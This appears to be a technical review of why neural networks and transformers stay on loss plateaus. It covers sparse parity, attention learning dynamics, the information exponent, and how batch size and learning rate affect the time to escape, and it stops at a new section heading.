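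This is only limited evidence for the Fourier gap, because a program that checks every possible set in a fixed order also has a progress measure, the number of sets checked so far. Barak and colleagues acknowledge this and use their measures only to rule out a search with no memory of earlier steps. The argument that the Fourier gap is the mechanism depends on the gradient calculation.

### Why the error stays near 50 percent

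Steady growth in the weights can produce a sudden drop in the error. Barak and colleagues proved this for an idealised network that splits the n inputs into k equal groups, with exactly one relevant input in each. The network computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums together. All the weights start at 1, and training uses the exact gradient in continuous time, so there is no noise.

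The gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight, so those weights stay at 1. Each relevant weight a grows at the rate a^(k−1), as in the chain of small factors, but starts from 1. The output reliably has the right sign only when each relevant weight is larger than the random total of the other inputs in its group. That total is typically about the square root of the group's size.

With k = 4 and groups of 100 inputs, the relevant weights have to grow from 1 to about 5 before the error falls below 49 percent, which takes 0.48 units of time. The weights then grow so fast that the error reaches zero by time 0.5. The network therefore spends 96 percent of its training time with an error of at least 49 percent.

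The theorem covers all k ≥ 3. The share of time left after the error falls below 49 percent shrinks at least as fast as (n/k)^(1−k/2), so making the groups four times larger halves this bound for k = 3 and quarters it for k = 4. Training in this model involves no randomness, so a long plateau followed by an abrupt escape is not in itself evidence that a network found the solution by chance.

Barak and colleagues also proved that online SGD can train this network with any batch size, even 1, if the initial signs are favourable and the learning rate follows a special schedule. Their bound on the number of steps grows roughly as (n/k)^(2k−1), or (n/4)^7 for k = 4, which is far too loose to predict actual training times.

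### Proofs for smoother targets

In September 2026, two papers by Akash Kumar extended the idea from parity to targets that vary smoothly with the inputs but depend on only a few directions in input space. Both papers track which directions the network's output depends on most. An alignment score is 1 if these are exactly the target's directions, and 0 if at least one of the target's directions is missing entirely. A separate test, which doesn't affect training, freezes the hidden units and measures how well a newly fitted output layer performs.

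*Awakening of the Buddha* (Kumar, 2026) studies two-layer ReLU networks whose weights all train together from very small random values. The targets are sums of cubic or damped cubic functions, each along a different direction. Kumar proves that, with high probability, the alignment score rises by at least 0.5 while the loss stays close to its initial value of 1. Over the same period, the error after refitting falls from almost 1 to about 0.6, so the hidden units already support a much better predictor than the network's current one.

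The network's own loss later falls below every value on the plateau, but the theorem guarantees only a tiny drop, about 4 × 10⁻⁸ for a single cubic direction. The theorem therefore proves that the features improve before the loss does, but not that the network eventually learns the target well.

The theorem's conditions are also far from those of ordinary training. It assumes Gaussian inputs and a gradient averaged exactly over all possible data. For two directions and a failure probability below 9 percent, the network needs at least 320 inputs. It also needs a suitable width and step size, and its initial weights may have to be exponentially small. Kumar states that the theorem gives no practical estimate of the width or amount of data required.

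Experiments in the same paper suggest that the effect also occurs outside these conditions. They used 16 inputs, 32 hidden units and 21 different targets, with 50 random starts for each target. The theorem does not cover one of these targets, a smooth function of one input multiplied by another input. After 200 updates on this target, the average alignment score had risen from 0.028 to 0.986 and the refitted error had fallen from 0.829 to 0.455, while the loss was still near 1.

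Kumar also proves a result for networks built from SwiGLU units, which multiply a smooth gate by a second weighted sum and are common in language models. As the scale ε of the initial weights shrinks, the network's most important direction can come arbitrarily close to the target's directions while the loss changes only by order ε³ or ε⁴, depending on the target. In the ε⁴ case, halving ε divides the bound on the change in loss by 16 and quadruples the guaranteed observation period. The result does not prove that the network finds every direction or that its loss later falls.

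### A plateau that comes from the optimiser

*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (Kumar, 2026) examines a different kind of plateau. Kumar trains with a simplified version of Muon, an optimiser that adjusts the gradient to have equal strength in every direction it contains. Each step then has a fixed length, as in the modular addition runs by Kumar and Sankaranarayanan.

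For an infinitely wide ReLU network with a fixed output layer, Kumar proves that the leading directions can match the target's exactly while the loss is still within 1 percent of its initial value. The loss later falls by at least 3 percent of the target's variance. The proof requires a target with at least two directions. The number of inputs must be at least 64 times the number of directions and at least 400 more than the number of directions, so a target with two directions needs at least 402 inputs.

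The timing depends on κ, the ratio of the initial weight scale to the effective step size. κ must exceed a minimum that the theorem doesn't specify. The network finds the directions within about κ/10 steps, or about 100 steps if κ = 1,000 is large enough. The 3 percent drop comes after roughly 6,600 steps if the output layer is as large as a 100-step plateau allows, and later if it has to be smaller.

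The plateau in this theorem largely follows from the setup, which fixes the output layer at such a small scale that, for the chosen period, the hidden units can hardly affect the output whatever they learn. The substantial result is that the hidden units still find the right directions.

Networks of ordinary width behaved similarly in many cases. Kumar trained networks on full batches with 33 combinations of target and step size, and the loss alternated between two levels for thousands of steps. In 29 of the combinations, the alignment of the weakest direction was still rising in the second half of training. But in three of the targets with 16 or more directions, that alignment ended below 0.2, so the networks had not found all the directions.

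In simpler linear models, Kumar traced the plateau to the fixed step length, which makes the weights jump back and forth across the minimum. Ordinary gradient descent with a suitable step size reached zero loss on the same problems. This plateau therefore has a different cause from the parity plateau, where the useful part of the gradient is weak. In deeper networks, training only the first layer left the average loss nearly flat, while that layer's alignment score rose by 0.38 to 0.53. When the later layers were also trained, at a slower rate than the first, the loss fell by 8 to 14 percent.

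Refitting the output layer can also reveal progress after a network has memorised its training data. In those modular addition runs, refitting on the training examples alone gave 90 percent accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network itself reached that level.

These proofs provide little evidence about batch size, because they all use exact or full-batch gradients. Parity is the only one of these tasks with evidence on small, noisy batches, and that evidence comes mainly from experiments. Kumar's tests on transformers were also limited.

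## What keeps a transformer on a plateau?

A network learning parity has to find a few relevant inputs among many. Transformers face a similar problem when an output depends on only a few tokens in a long sequence, and they use attention to find those tokens. On many tasks, the plateau lasts until attention concentrates on the right tokens. Attention learns slowly because its gradient depends on later weights, which also learn slowly while attention is spread over the whole sequence.

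### Why attention and the later weights delay each other

An attention head scores each of the T tokens in a sequence, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head averages the tokens' vectors using these weights, and later layers compute the prediction from that average. At the start of training the scores are nearly equal, so every token has a weight of about 1/T. In a sequence of 500 tokens, a single relevant token then makes up about 0.2 percent of the average, so the later layers get only a faint signal from it.

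Attention can stall for a different reason. Its gradient measures how the loss would change if some attention shifted from one token to another. If the later weights map all tokens to the same output, this shift doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is zero.

This is easiest to see in a task from *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026). A one-layer transformer is trained to detect whether a string contains a hidden target symbol. It has one output weight per symbol, and its prediction is the attention-weighted average of the output weights, minus 1. When all the output weights are equal, the average is the same wherever the head attends. In a run with 50 symbols, the target's output weight first grew larger than the others. Attention then began to shift at about step 31 and was almost entirely on the target by step 127.

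Han and Ghoshdastidar also proved that the order of training attention and the output weights matters. Starting from uniform attention, taking one gradient step on attention and then training only the output weights fails for at least one target symbol, however long the training continues. Taking one step on the output weights, then one on attention, and then training the output weights further succeeds for every target symbol. In their experiments, the first order reached 76 percent accuracy and the second reached 100 percent.

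The output-first order matched ordinary joint training on five of six tasks. On the sixth, where the string must contain two target symbols, it reached 93 percent, no better than training attention alone, while joint training reached 99 percent. The network for this task had four heads with random output weights, so some heads may have favoured a target symbol from the start and given attention a useful gradient.

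The idea predates these proofs. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (Snell, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) studied translation networks that combined attention with recurrent layers. Even with attention frozen at uniform weights, the networks learned which words translate to which from how often words appeared together. In normal training, attention could then build on what the networks had learned this way.

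Snell and colleagues tested what happens when counts of which input and output words appear together carry no information. They trained networks to copy sequences that always contained the same 40 words in a different order, so every input word appeared with every output word equally often. Some of the 20 runs failed to learn. When each sequence used 40 words from a vocabulary of 60, all 20 runs succeeded, although the copying rule was the same.

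### Two equations for the wait

Zucchet and colleagues reduced this circular dependence to a model small enough to solve. The input is a sequence of T random vectors of d numbers each, and the target is the last vector multiplied by a fixed matrix W*. The network has one attention score per position and one weight matrix W. It averages the vectors using attention and multiplies the result by W, so it has to learn both which position to attend to and how to transform the vector there.

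If attention starts uniform and W starts at zero, two numbers describe the whole run. The first, w, is the component of W in the direction of W*, and it has to grow from 0 to about √d. The second, Δa, is the lead of the last token's score over the other scores. The attention on the last token is then

α = 1 / (1 + (T − 1) × e^(−Δa))

which starts at 1/T. Close to the start of training, and for large T and d, the two numbers change at the rates

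dw/dt = (1 + Δa) / (T√d)

dΔa/dt = w / (T√d)

The first equation contains a constant positive term, so w starts growing at once. The second has no such term, so Δa cannot change until w is above zero. After that, each speeds up the other. This model can leave its plateau because softmax gives the right token a little weight from the beginning, whereas a chain of factors that all start at exactly zero would stay there forever.

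Both rates are proportional to 1/(T√d), so the wait is long when sequences are long or the vectors have many dimensions. Solving the two equations gives the escape time quoted earlier, (T√d / 2) × ln(εT√d). Only d is under the square root. In simulations of the full model, the plateau lasted

1.51 × T^0.99 × d^0.49

units of time, which confirms that reading. Doubling the sequence length doubles the wait, while the dimension has to quadruple to have the same effect.

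The formula is less reliable for the absolute length of the wait. With T = 512, d = 64 and a required loss drop of 80 percent (ε = 0.8), it gives about 16,600 units of time, but the fitted law gives about 5,600. The estimates differ because the two equations treat attention as growing in proportion to Δa, whereas softmax makes it grow exponentially.

Putting the exponential back gives a better estimate. While α is small, it is roughly e^Δa / T, and the rates become dw/dt = α/√d and dΔa/dt = αw/√d. Dividing the second rate by the first and integrating gives Δa = w²/2. The total time is then T√d multiplied by the area under e^(−w²/2) for positive w, which is √(π/2), or about 1.25. For the same T and d, this is about 5,100 units, close to the simulations.

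The theory assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Zucchet and colleagues compared it with SGD at a batch size of 32, using random initial weights and T = d = 256. The loss, attention and w all followed the predicted curves closely, so gradient noise at that batch size seems to have little effect on timing in this model.

Full transformers also escaped suddenly, but their exponents differed from the toy model's. On a version of the task where the relevant token carried a marker and could be anywhere in the sequence, the plateau of a two-layer, four-head transformer trained with Adam grew as d^1.29 × T^0.80. With one layer and one head, the exponent for T was 0.57 with Adam and 1.07 with SGD, and on the hardest versions SGD took almost a hundred times as many steps. The toy model therefore predicts which changes lengthen a transformer's plateau, but not the size of their effect.

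The plateau lengthened much faster with sequence length on a recall task. Each sequence lists pairs of tokens and ends with the first token of one pair, and the network has to output its partner. Solving this usually takes an induction head, which needs two attention layers with sparse patterns. Doubling the number of pairs made the plateau almost five times as long, while doubling the vocabulary made it about 1.7 times as long. Both attention patterns appeared in a single escape. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that each layer adds its own dependence on sequence length, but did not test this.

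### How repetition shortens the plateau, and what it costs

In the toy model, two changes to the data should shorten the plateau. The first is to repeat the relevant token within the sequence. If it appears B times, uniform attention gives it a total weight of B/T from the start, and the escape time becomes proportional to T√d/B. Four copies should therefore cut the escape time to about a quarter, and the simulations matched this almost exactly.

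The second is to use the same token in many different sequences. In a fraction p of the examples, Zucchet and colleagues replaced the relevant vector with one fixed vector. The network soon learns what to do with that vector, and this is enough for attention to start moving towards the right position. Once attention has moved, the network also learns faster about all the other vectors. The escape time becomes proportional to

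T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64, repeating the vector in half of the examples shortens the wait by 75 percent, but repeating it in a tenth of them shortens the wait by only about 17 percent. With d = 1,024, repeating it in a tenth of the examples shortens the wait by 70 percent. As p approaches 1, the effect of d disappears and the wait depends only on T.

On the recall task, networks escaped the plateau up to four times faster with repetition within sequences, and up to twice as fast with repetition across sequences. These speedups were measured on test data without any repetition, so the networks had learned something that also applied to such data.

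In the toy model, networks trained with repetition across sequences have a lower test loss only for a while. They later improve more slowly because most directions in the data appear less often. Full transformers can also learn the wrong rule when the queried token appears several times in a sequence. Picking the token's most frequent partner can then work well, but it fails on sequences without repetition. More repetition always sped up learning on the training data, but with a lot of repetition, test accuracy stayed low for a long time and began to rise only late in training.

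A larger experiment found the same trade-off. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter language model on invented biographies, each giving six facts about a person, such as a birthplace and an employer. The model first learned how common each answer was overall. It then stayed on a plateau, with almost no knowledge of individuals, for a time nearly proportional to the number of people in the data.

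When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the model learned the rarer people more slowly and could overfit to the common ones. An even mix is best once the plateau is over, because every person counts equally towards the total. The model stored more knowledge when the mix was adjusted during training than with any fixed mix tested.

### What the network does during the plateau

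Gopalani and Hu looked inside transformers while the loss was flat. Their main task was adding neighbouring numbers in a sequence, as described earlier. They trained a one-layer, single-head model online with Adam and a batch size of 256. They left out softmax because earlier research had suggested that its small gradients cause plateaus. The loss still plateaued without it, though the plateau was longer with softmax.

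During the plateau, much of the network's output after the first number consisted of repeats. Within about 50 training steps, roughly 80 percent of its output tokens were identical to the next token. The untrained network did not do this, so the repetition came from the first steps of gradient descent.

The hidden states, the vectors from which the network computes each output, came to point in nearly the same direction. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, rose to about 0.95, excluding the first output position. The similarity appeared only after the attention layer. Attention would produce this similarity if it passed much the same mixture of tokens to every position, but Gopalani and Hu leave the cause open.

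The repeats appear even in a task with running totals, where the correct output never has the same number twice in a row, so they do not simply reflect repeats in the training data. During the plateau, the network still used only a few different numbers, and the cosine similarity reached 0.8. When the correct output was the first input number repeated 16 times, the loss had no plateau. Constant outputs are apparently easy for a transformer to learn, which may be why it produces them first.

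Gopalani and Hu also measured the share of all attention that fell on the right positions, using absolute values because attention without softmax can be negative. This share rose steadily from near 0 to near 0.8 over the run. Much of the early rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling and both the repeats and the similarity between hidden states were declining. The share is a hidden progress measure like those for parity, but computing it requires knowing the right positions in advance.

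### Changing attention directly

A steady rise before the escape does not prove that attention causes the delay, so Gopalani and Hu changed attention during training. When they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the first step, the network learned sooner, and the cosine similarity peaked briefly at about 0.6. Starting the same change at step 25, 50 or 75 also helped. When they multiplied that attention by 0.5 or 0.2 instead, the plateau, the repeats and the similar hidden states all lasted longer.

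They also took parts from a fully trained network, fixed them in place, and trained the rest from random weights. The plateau practically disappeared when they fixed the embeddings and the weights that determine the attention pattern. It remained when they fixed the MLP (the feedforward layers that follow attention), and when they fixed the embeddings and final output layer but trained attention from scratch.

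This is compatible with the idea that untrained later weights hold attention back, because the toy model has the same imbalance. With T = 512 and d = 64, a normal run takes a little over 5,000 units of time. If W is correct from the start and stays fixed, attention still has to grow from 1/512, which takes about 500 units. If attention is correct from the start, W takes only about 50. In the transformer, a trained MLP may help even less, because the attention layer's other weights, which process the tokens it selects, were still untrained.

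Good attention weights help little, though, if the other weights cannot adapt to them. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a four-layer transformer to fill in missing entries of 7 × 7 matrices. For about 15,000 steps, it copied the visible entries and predicted values near zero for the missing ones. They then replaced the network's attention weights at step 4,000 with those from the end of training, without training it further. Its error on the missing entries stayed at about 0.22, compared with 0.013 for the finished network.

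The biography experiments support the same account at a larger scale. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet and colleagues trained new models from scratch while replacing their attention patterns with those from a checkpoint of a reference model. When the checkpoint came from after the reference model's plateau, the new model had no plateau. Among checkpoints from during the plateau, later ones helped more.

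The reference model's attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the model was learning how common each answer was, so its attention had moved toward words such as "born in" and away from the person's name, which it would need later.

Attention may not explain the whole biography plateau. A model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the facts belong to that person, and this takes longer when there are more people. Models with recurrent layers instead of attention went through the same phases, so the data can cause a plateau even in a network without attention.

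Baherwani and colleagues tested how far attention accounts for the effect of sequence length. In their task, a simple rule determines each row of coloured cells from the row before it, and the network needs to look at three neighbouring cells in that earlier row. Plateaus were longer when rows were longer, and with 512 cells per row, no network made progress in 10,000 steps. When they raised the attention scores of the correct cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length. Changing the number of rules or colours mostly didn't affect the plateau's length, except where the task became too hard to learn.

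### One attention pattern at a time

Many tasks need several attention patterns, and a transformer may go through a separate delay for each. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on generated sequences in which each token depended on the previous 12. Those 12 tokens formed three groups of four, which influenced the next token to different degrees. The transformer had three attention heads, one for each group.

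At first, all three heads attended to the most influential group. One head then moved to the second group while the other two stayed, and finally each head attended to a different group. Yüksel and colleagues compared the network at each stage with transformers that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens, and its predictions came close to those of each in turn. The network therefore learned to attend to and use one group of tokens after another.

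The heads separate for the same reason as the near-identical hidden units described earlier. When Yüksel and colleagues gave all the heads in a simplified version of the network identical starting weights, the network learned only the first pattern. Small random differences in those weights were enough to start the later stages, and larger differences started them sooner. When all three groups had equal influence, the network learned one pattern first and then the other two together.

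These results complicate one explanation of why extra heads help. Baherwani and colleagues found that adding heads lowered the final loss on both of their artificial tasks. They suggested that each head searches for patterns independently, so adding heads raises the chance that one will find the right pattern. In the experiments by Yüksel and colleagues, the heads began by learning the same pattern, which is not what we would expect if they searched independently. However, the tasks differ, and no output bit was more important than the others on the task where the network learned them one by one.

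### Signs of the same behaviour in language models

Some of these features also appear early in the training of real language models. Gopalani and Hu tested Pythia, a family of open models released with saved copies from throughout training. They had models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters generate eight tokens in response to each of 100 science questions. Before training, the hidden states for these tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.65. Within a few training steps, it rose above 0.9, and many answers were a single repeated token, such as a line break.

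OLMo-2, another open model, showed a similar pattern at 7 billion parameters. The similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest saved copy, and had fallen to about 0.43 by step 600. Gopalani and Hu measured only outputs and hidden states in these language models. They did not change the models' attention, so they did not test whether slow attention learning causes the repeats there, as it does in the small networks. Language models also have no single correct attention pattern to measure progress against.

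Baherwani and colleagues did change attention in Pythia models, but at later stages of training and for particular skills, such as completing a repeated string or continuing a numbered list. For each skill, they took the saved copy of the model from just before the skill appeared and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 heads with those from the next saved copy, leaving everything else unchanged. This recovered most of the later copy's performance, so the rest of the earlier model could already use the right tokens.

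The matrix network at step 4,000 did not benefit in this way from its transplanted attention weights. It was still about 11,000 steps from escape, whereas the Pythia copies were mostly 1,000 steps apart, so the later Pythia weights may simply have had time to develop. The Pythia tests covered models of up to 410 million parameters and fairly simple skills, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for larger models or harder skills.

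## What does theory say about batch size and the time to escape?

The attention models in the previous section assume exact gradients, so batch size does not appear in their equations. Theorists have calculated its effect in a simpler task, where a single unit must find one hidden direction among many. In that task, increasing the batch size reduces the number of steps proportionally, up to a limit that depends on the number of inputs and on how weak the first learning signal is. Beyond that limit, larger batches do not reduce the number of steps further.

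### One hidden direction and the information exponent

Each input x is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is f(w*·x), where w* is a hidden vector of length 1 and w*·x is the sum of the entries of x weighted by w*. The network is a single unit that outputs f(w·x). It uses the same f as the target, so it only has to turn its weight vector w towards w*. Training rescales w to length 1 after every step. The overlap m = w·w* measures progress, from 0 when w and w* are perpendicular to 1 when they coincide.

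The length of the wait depends on f. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, captured this dependence in a single number, the information exponent. It uses the Hermite polynomials, the first three of which are

He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z

If z is a standard Gaussian variable, any two different Hermite polynomials in z are uncorrelated. A function of z that doesn't grow too fast can therefore be written in exactly one way as a sum of a constant and multiples of these polynomials. The function's information exponent l is the lowest degree above zero in this sum.

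The function z³ equals He₃ + 3He₁, so its exponent is 1. The function z² equals He₂ + 1, so its exponent is 2. The function z³ − 3z is He₃, so its exponent is 3; subtracting 3z removes the part of z³ that correlates with z. Common activation functions such as ReLU and the sigmoid have exponent 1. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) gives |z| as an example with exponent 2 and z² × e^(−z²) as one with exponent 4. Exponents above 2 are unusual, but they produce the longest plateaus.

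The exponent matters because the average product of He_j(w·x) and He_j(w*·x) is proportional to m^j. If a function's lowest degree is 3, the loss is therefore nearly flat while m³ is small. For f = z³ − 3z, the average loss is proportional to 1 − m³. At an overlap of m = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 percent below its value at m = 0, and at m = 0.5 it is only 12.5 percent below.

### Why a random start needs about d^(l−1) examples

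A random weight vector of length 1 has a small overlap with any given direction. In d dimensions, the squares of its overlaps with d mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1. All directions are equally likely, so each square averages 1/d, and the typical overlap is about 1/√d, or 0.1 with 100 inputs.

The slope of 1 − m^l is proportional to m^(l−1), so each step with learning rate η raises the overlap by about η × m^(l−1), ignoring constants. This is the growth law of the chain of small factors again, with l in place of the number of factors. The starting value now comes from the number of inputs instead of the scale of the initial weights. For l of 3 or more, growing from 1/√d to a sizeable overlap takes about

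d^(l/2−1) / η steps

A high learning rate would therefore make the wait short, but gradient noise limits how high it can be. The gradient from one example is a multiple of the input vector, whose length is about √d, and nearly all of that length points in useless directions. Averaging over a batch of B examples reduces the squared length of this noise from about d to d/B. The step adds the noise to the weights, and rescaling them to length 1 then shrinks the overlap by a fraction of about η²d/B. The signal raises the overlap by a fraction of about η × m^(l−2). At the starting overlap of 1/√d, the signal wins only if

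η < B / d^(l/2)

With one example per step, the largest usable learning rate is about d^(−l/2), so the wait is d^(l/2−1) × d^(l/2) = d^(l−1) steps, which use the same number of examples. Ben Arous and colleagues derived the same limit another way, by requiring that the random changes in the overlap over the whole run add up to no more than the initial overlap.

| Information exponent | Example of f | Examples needed | With d = 100 |
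|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z³ | d | 100 |
| 2 | z² | d ln d | 460 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | d² | 10,000 |
| 4 | z² × e^(−z²) | d³ | 1,000,000 |

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that the network finds w* if the number of examples exceeds these amounts by at least a logarithmic factor, and that the overlap stays near zero if the number is far below them. For exponents of 3 or more, the second result covers only learning rates up to roughly the limit above. For odd exponents, the first result requires a positive initial overlap, which half of all random starts have. Under the growth law, a negative overlap moves towards zero, where the average gradient vanishes.

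Once the overlap is sizeable, the rest of training takes only about d more examples, whatever the exponent. With d = 100 and an exponent of 3, this is about 1 percent of the total. In simulations with 3,000 inputs, Ben Arous and colleagues gave the network 300,000 examples for f = z² and 90 million for f = z³ − 3z. In both cases, escaping the plateau used almost all of the examples. When they started the network at an overlap of 0.5, it learned both functions quickly.

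The runs from a random start also varied widely, while those from 0.5 followed almost the same path. At the highest usable learning rate, the accumulated noise is about as large as the initial overlap, so chance affects when a run escapes, even though the average gradient points in the right direction throughout.

### How far a larger batch helps

Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning and Information Exponents*, extended this analysis to batches of any size. A batch of B examples permits a learning rate B times as high, so the number of steps falls to

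d^(l−1) / B

and the total number of examples stays at d^(l−1). This saving lasts until the learning rate reaches a ceiling of about 1, which happens when the batch size is about d^(l/2). From then on, the learning rate cannot rise any further, so the number of steps stays at d^(l/2−1) and every increase in batch size adds to the total number of examples. In this model, d^(l/2) is therefore the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches save few steps. For exponents 1 and 2, it is about d.

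With d = 100, an exponent of 3 and all constants set to 1, the figures are:

| Batch size | Highest usable learning rate | Steps to escape | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 10 | 50,000 |

The best batch size is 1,000, which gives the shortest time to escape without using extra data. With a budget of 20,000 examples, a run with a batch size of 1,000 would escape after using half the data. A batch size of 5,000 would allow only four steps, so the run would end on the plateau.

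The saving depends on raising the learning rate. If the batch size goes from 1 to 1,000 but the learning rate stays at 0.001, the escape still takes 10,000 steps and uses 10 million examples.

The table is reliable for proportions, but not for actual batch sizes. In Arnaboldi and colleagues' formula for f = z³ − 3z, the noise term's coefficient is 96 times the signal term's. With 100 inputs, this factor raises the best batch size from 1,000 to at least about 5,000.

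The change at the critical batch size is also likely to be gradual. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026) solves the case of a single linear unit exactly. The highest stable learning rate grows in proportion to the batch size at first and then levels off, and the rate of convergence per example is 1/(d + B + 1), where d is the number of inputs and B is the batch size. With 100 inputs, training in batches of 100 takes about twice as many examples as training on single examples, and training in batches of 1,000 takes almost eleven times as many. A linear unit has exponent 1 and no long plateau, so these figures don't carry over directly to harder targets.

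### The self-interaction term

The upper limit on the learning rate comes from the square loss, which is half the squared difference between the label and the network's output. Its gradient has two parts. The first depends on the product of label and output and turns w towards w*. The second, which Arnaboldi and colleagues call the self-interaction term, depends only on the network's output. On average, it points along w, so it changes the length of w but not its direction. When the step is small, rescaling w to length 1 cancels this change.

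In a large step, the self-interaction term can overwhelm the existing weights. For f = z³ − 3z, the formulas from Arnaboldi and colleagues give the average step exactly. If s is 18 times the learning rate, the new weight vector before rescaling is

(1 − s) w + s m² w*

Suppose the batch is so large that the noise is negligible, and the overlap starts at 0.1. With s = 0.5, the overlap rises to 0.11 after one step and reaches 0.5 after ten. With s = 5, the first coefficient is −4, so the step reverses the direction of the weights. The overlap is −0.088 after one step and 0.097 after two, slightly lower than at the start. Raising s further does not help, because the self-interaction term grows as fast as the signal.

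Between these cases, at s = 1, the old weights cancel and only the signal is left. But the signal's length is 0.01, so the noise would be much larger than the signal unless the batch were very large. This fits earlier work that Arnaboldi and colleagues cite, in which a network learns the direction in a single very large step. That step needs a batch of about d^l examples, or a million for d = 100 and l = 3, which is 100 times as many as training with small batches uses in total.

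The self-interaction term disappears if training uses the correlation loss, which is 1 minus the product of label and output. Its gradient contains only the useful part, and for the same target the average step becomes

w + s m² w*

With s = 5 and again no noise, the overlap now rises from 0.1 to 0.15, 0.25, 0.51 and 0.91 in four steps. Arnaboldi and colleagues proved that with this loss, the number of steps keeps falling as d^(l−1)/B until the batch size approaches d^(l−1). In the worked example, training with a batch size of 5,000 therefore takes 2 steps instead of 10, which brings the total back to 10,000 examples.

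Using the correlation loss has the same effect as giving the network a very small output layer, which makes the network's output negligible next to the label. Many theoretical papers assume a negligible output for convenience, so their results leave out the ceiling.

For the square loss, the theorem gives only an upper bound on the number of steps needed to escape. The claim that larger batches cannot do better rests on a less formal calculation and on simulations. In the simulations, which used f = z³ − 3z, ordinary SGD failed to escape when the learning rate kept rising with the batch size beyond the critical point, while SGD on the correlation loss escaped. A third method, which kept the square loss but removed the part of each gradient along w, also escaped, which is good evidence that this part causes the failure.

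The correlation loss is a poor choice for the rest of training, because the correct function does not minimise it. In the simulations, networks trained on it left the plateau sooner but then stalled at a higher error. Arnaboldi and colleagues got the best result by training on the correlation loss until the loss fell below 60 percent of its initial value, then switching to the square loss with a gradually falling learning rate. For exponents of 1 or 2, the correlation loss offers no advantage.

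### What the assumptions leave out

The first assumption is that the inputs are Gaussian and vary equally in every direction, which excludes images, text and most other real data. When some directions vary more than others, d may no longer be the right measure of difficulty. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (2025) finds that, for ordinary SGD on such inputs, the number of examples needed depends on how the variance is distributed rather than on d. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which correlations between the hidden variables lower the effective exponent and speed up learning. The d^(l−1) law may therefore overestimate the escape time on structured data.

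The second assumption is that training is online, with fresh data at every step. This excludes multi-pass training, which can escape with far fewer examples. For f = z³ − 3z, *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) reports that about d examples are enough if SGD reuses them. Zhou and colleagues consider online training a fair approximation for large language models, which see most of their data only once or twice.

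This theory also keeps the second layer fixed, which rules out another way to shorten the plateau. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) studies a method that uses each example twice, first to update the second layer and then to update the first. After the first update, the second-layer weight contains a term proportional to the label, so the gradient for the first layer contains the square of the label. Squaring can lower the exponent. For z³ − 3z, it lowers the exponent from 3 to 2, because the square correlates with z² − 1.

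If the second layer's learning rate is high enough, the number of examples needed falls from about d² to about d, apart from logarithmic factors. If the rate is low, the squared term is too weak to matter and the number stays at about d². With a suitable learning rate, a network that trains both layers may therefore escape much sooner than the times in the table.

Finally, the theory assumes that the learning rate rises with the batch size and stays within the limit, so it does not cover runs that use the same learning rate at every batch size. A learning rate above the limit can keep training on the plateau. *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) analyses training on single examples with a learning rate proportional to 1/d, which for exponent 3 is about √d times the limit. In that case, if the weights start at the length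 where growth and shrinkage balance, the overlap hovers around zero because it is pulled back after each random move away. For exponent 2, the average force can point towards zero or away from it, and for f = z² the direction depends on the learning rate and on how much random error the labels contain.

The restriction to one unit with the right f is less serious, at least for the number of examples. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) proved in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* that wide two-layer networks also need at least about d^(l−1) examples when l is 2 or more. Their proof covers ordinary SGD without rescaling the weights, but it assumes Gaussian inputs, the correlation loss and a batch size of 1. They expect larger batches to reduce the number of steps but not the number of examples required.

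The analysis also covers targets with several hidden directions. If the target is a product of p smooth, bounded functions with mean zero, each along its own direction, the exponent is p. Such a target resembles sparse parity but is smooth, and the bound of d^(p−1) examples grows the same way as the estimate from the Fourier gap.

Beyond a single unit, the evidence on batch size comes from simulations. Arnaboldi and colleagues trained 30 tanh units with 512 inputs on the target tanh(z₁z₂z₃), where each z is the input's component along one of three hidden directions. Larger batches again reduced the number of steps needed to escape. When four units with 256 inputs were trained on z³ − 3z, only the correlation loss worked once the batch size and learning rate exceeded the critical point.

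A low exponent doesn't guarantee a short wait either. If the target is sin(u·x) and the hidden vector u has length √d instead of 1, the exponent is 1, but the target oscillates so quickly that the average gradient is exponentially small. Barzilai and Shamir proved that for this target, with enough inputs and a learning rate of at most 1/d, a two-layer network's loss stays almost exactly at its starting value for at least e^(d^(1/3)) steps.

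A unit with the wrong f may never learn. Ben Arous and colleagues give the example of a linear unit trained on z² − 1. Its average loss is the same for every direction of w, so training has no signal to accumulate, and neither more steps nor larger batches can help.

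## How much does a larger batch shorten the wait in measured training runs?

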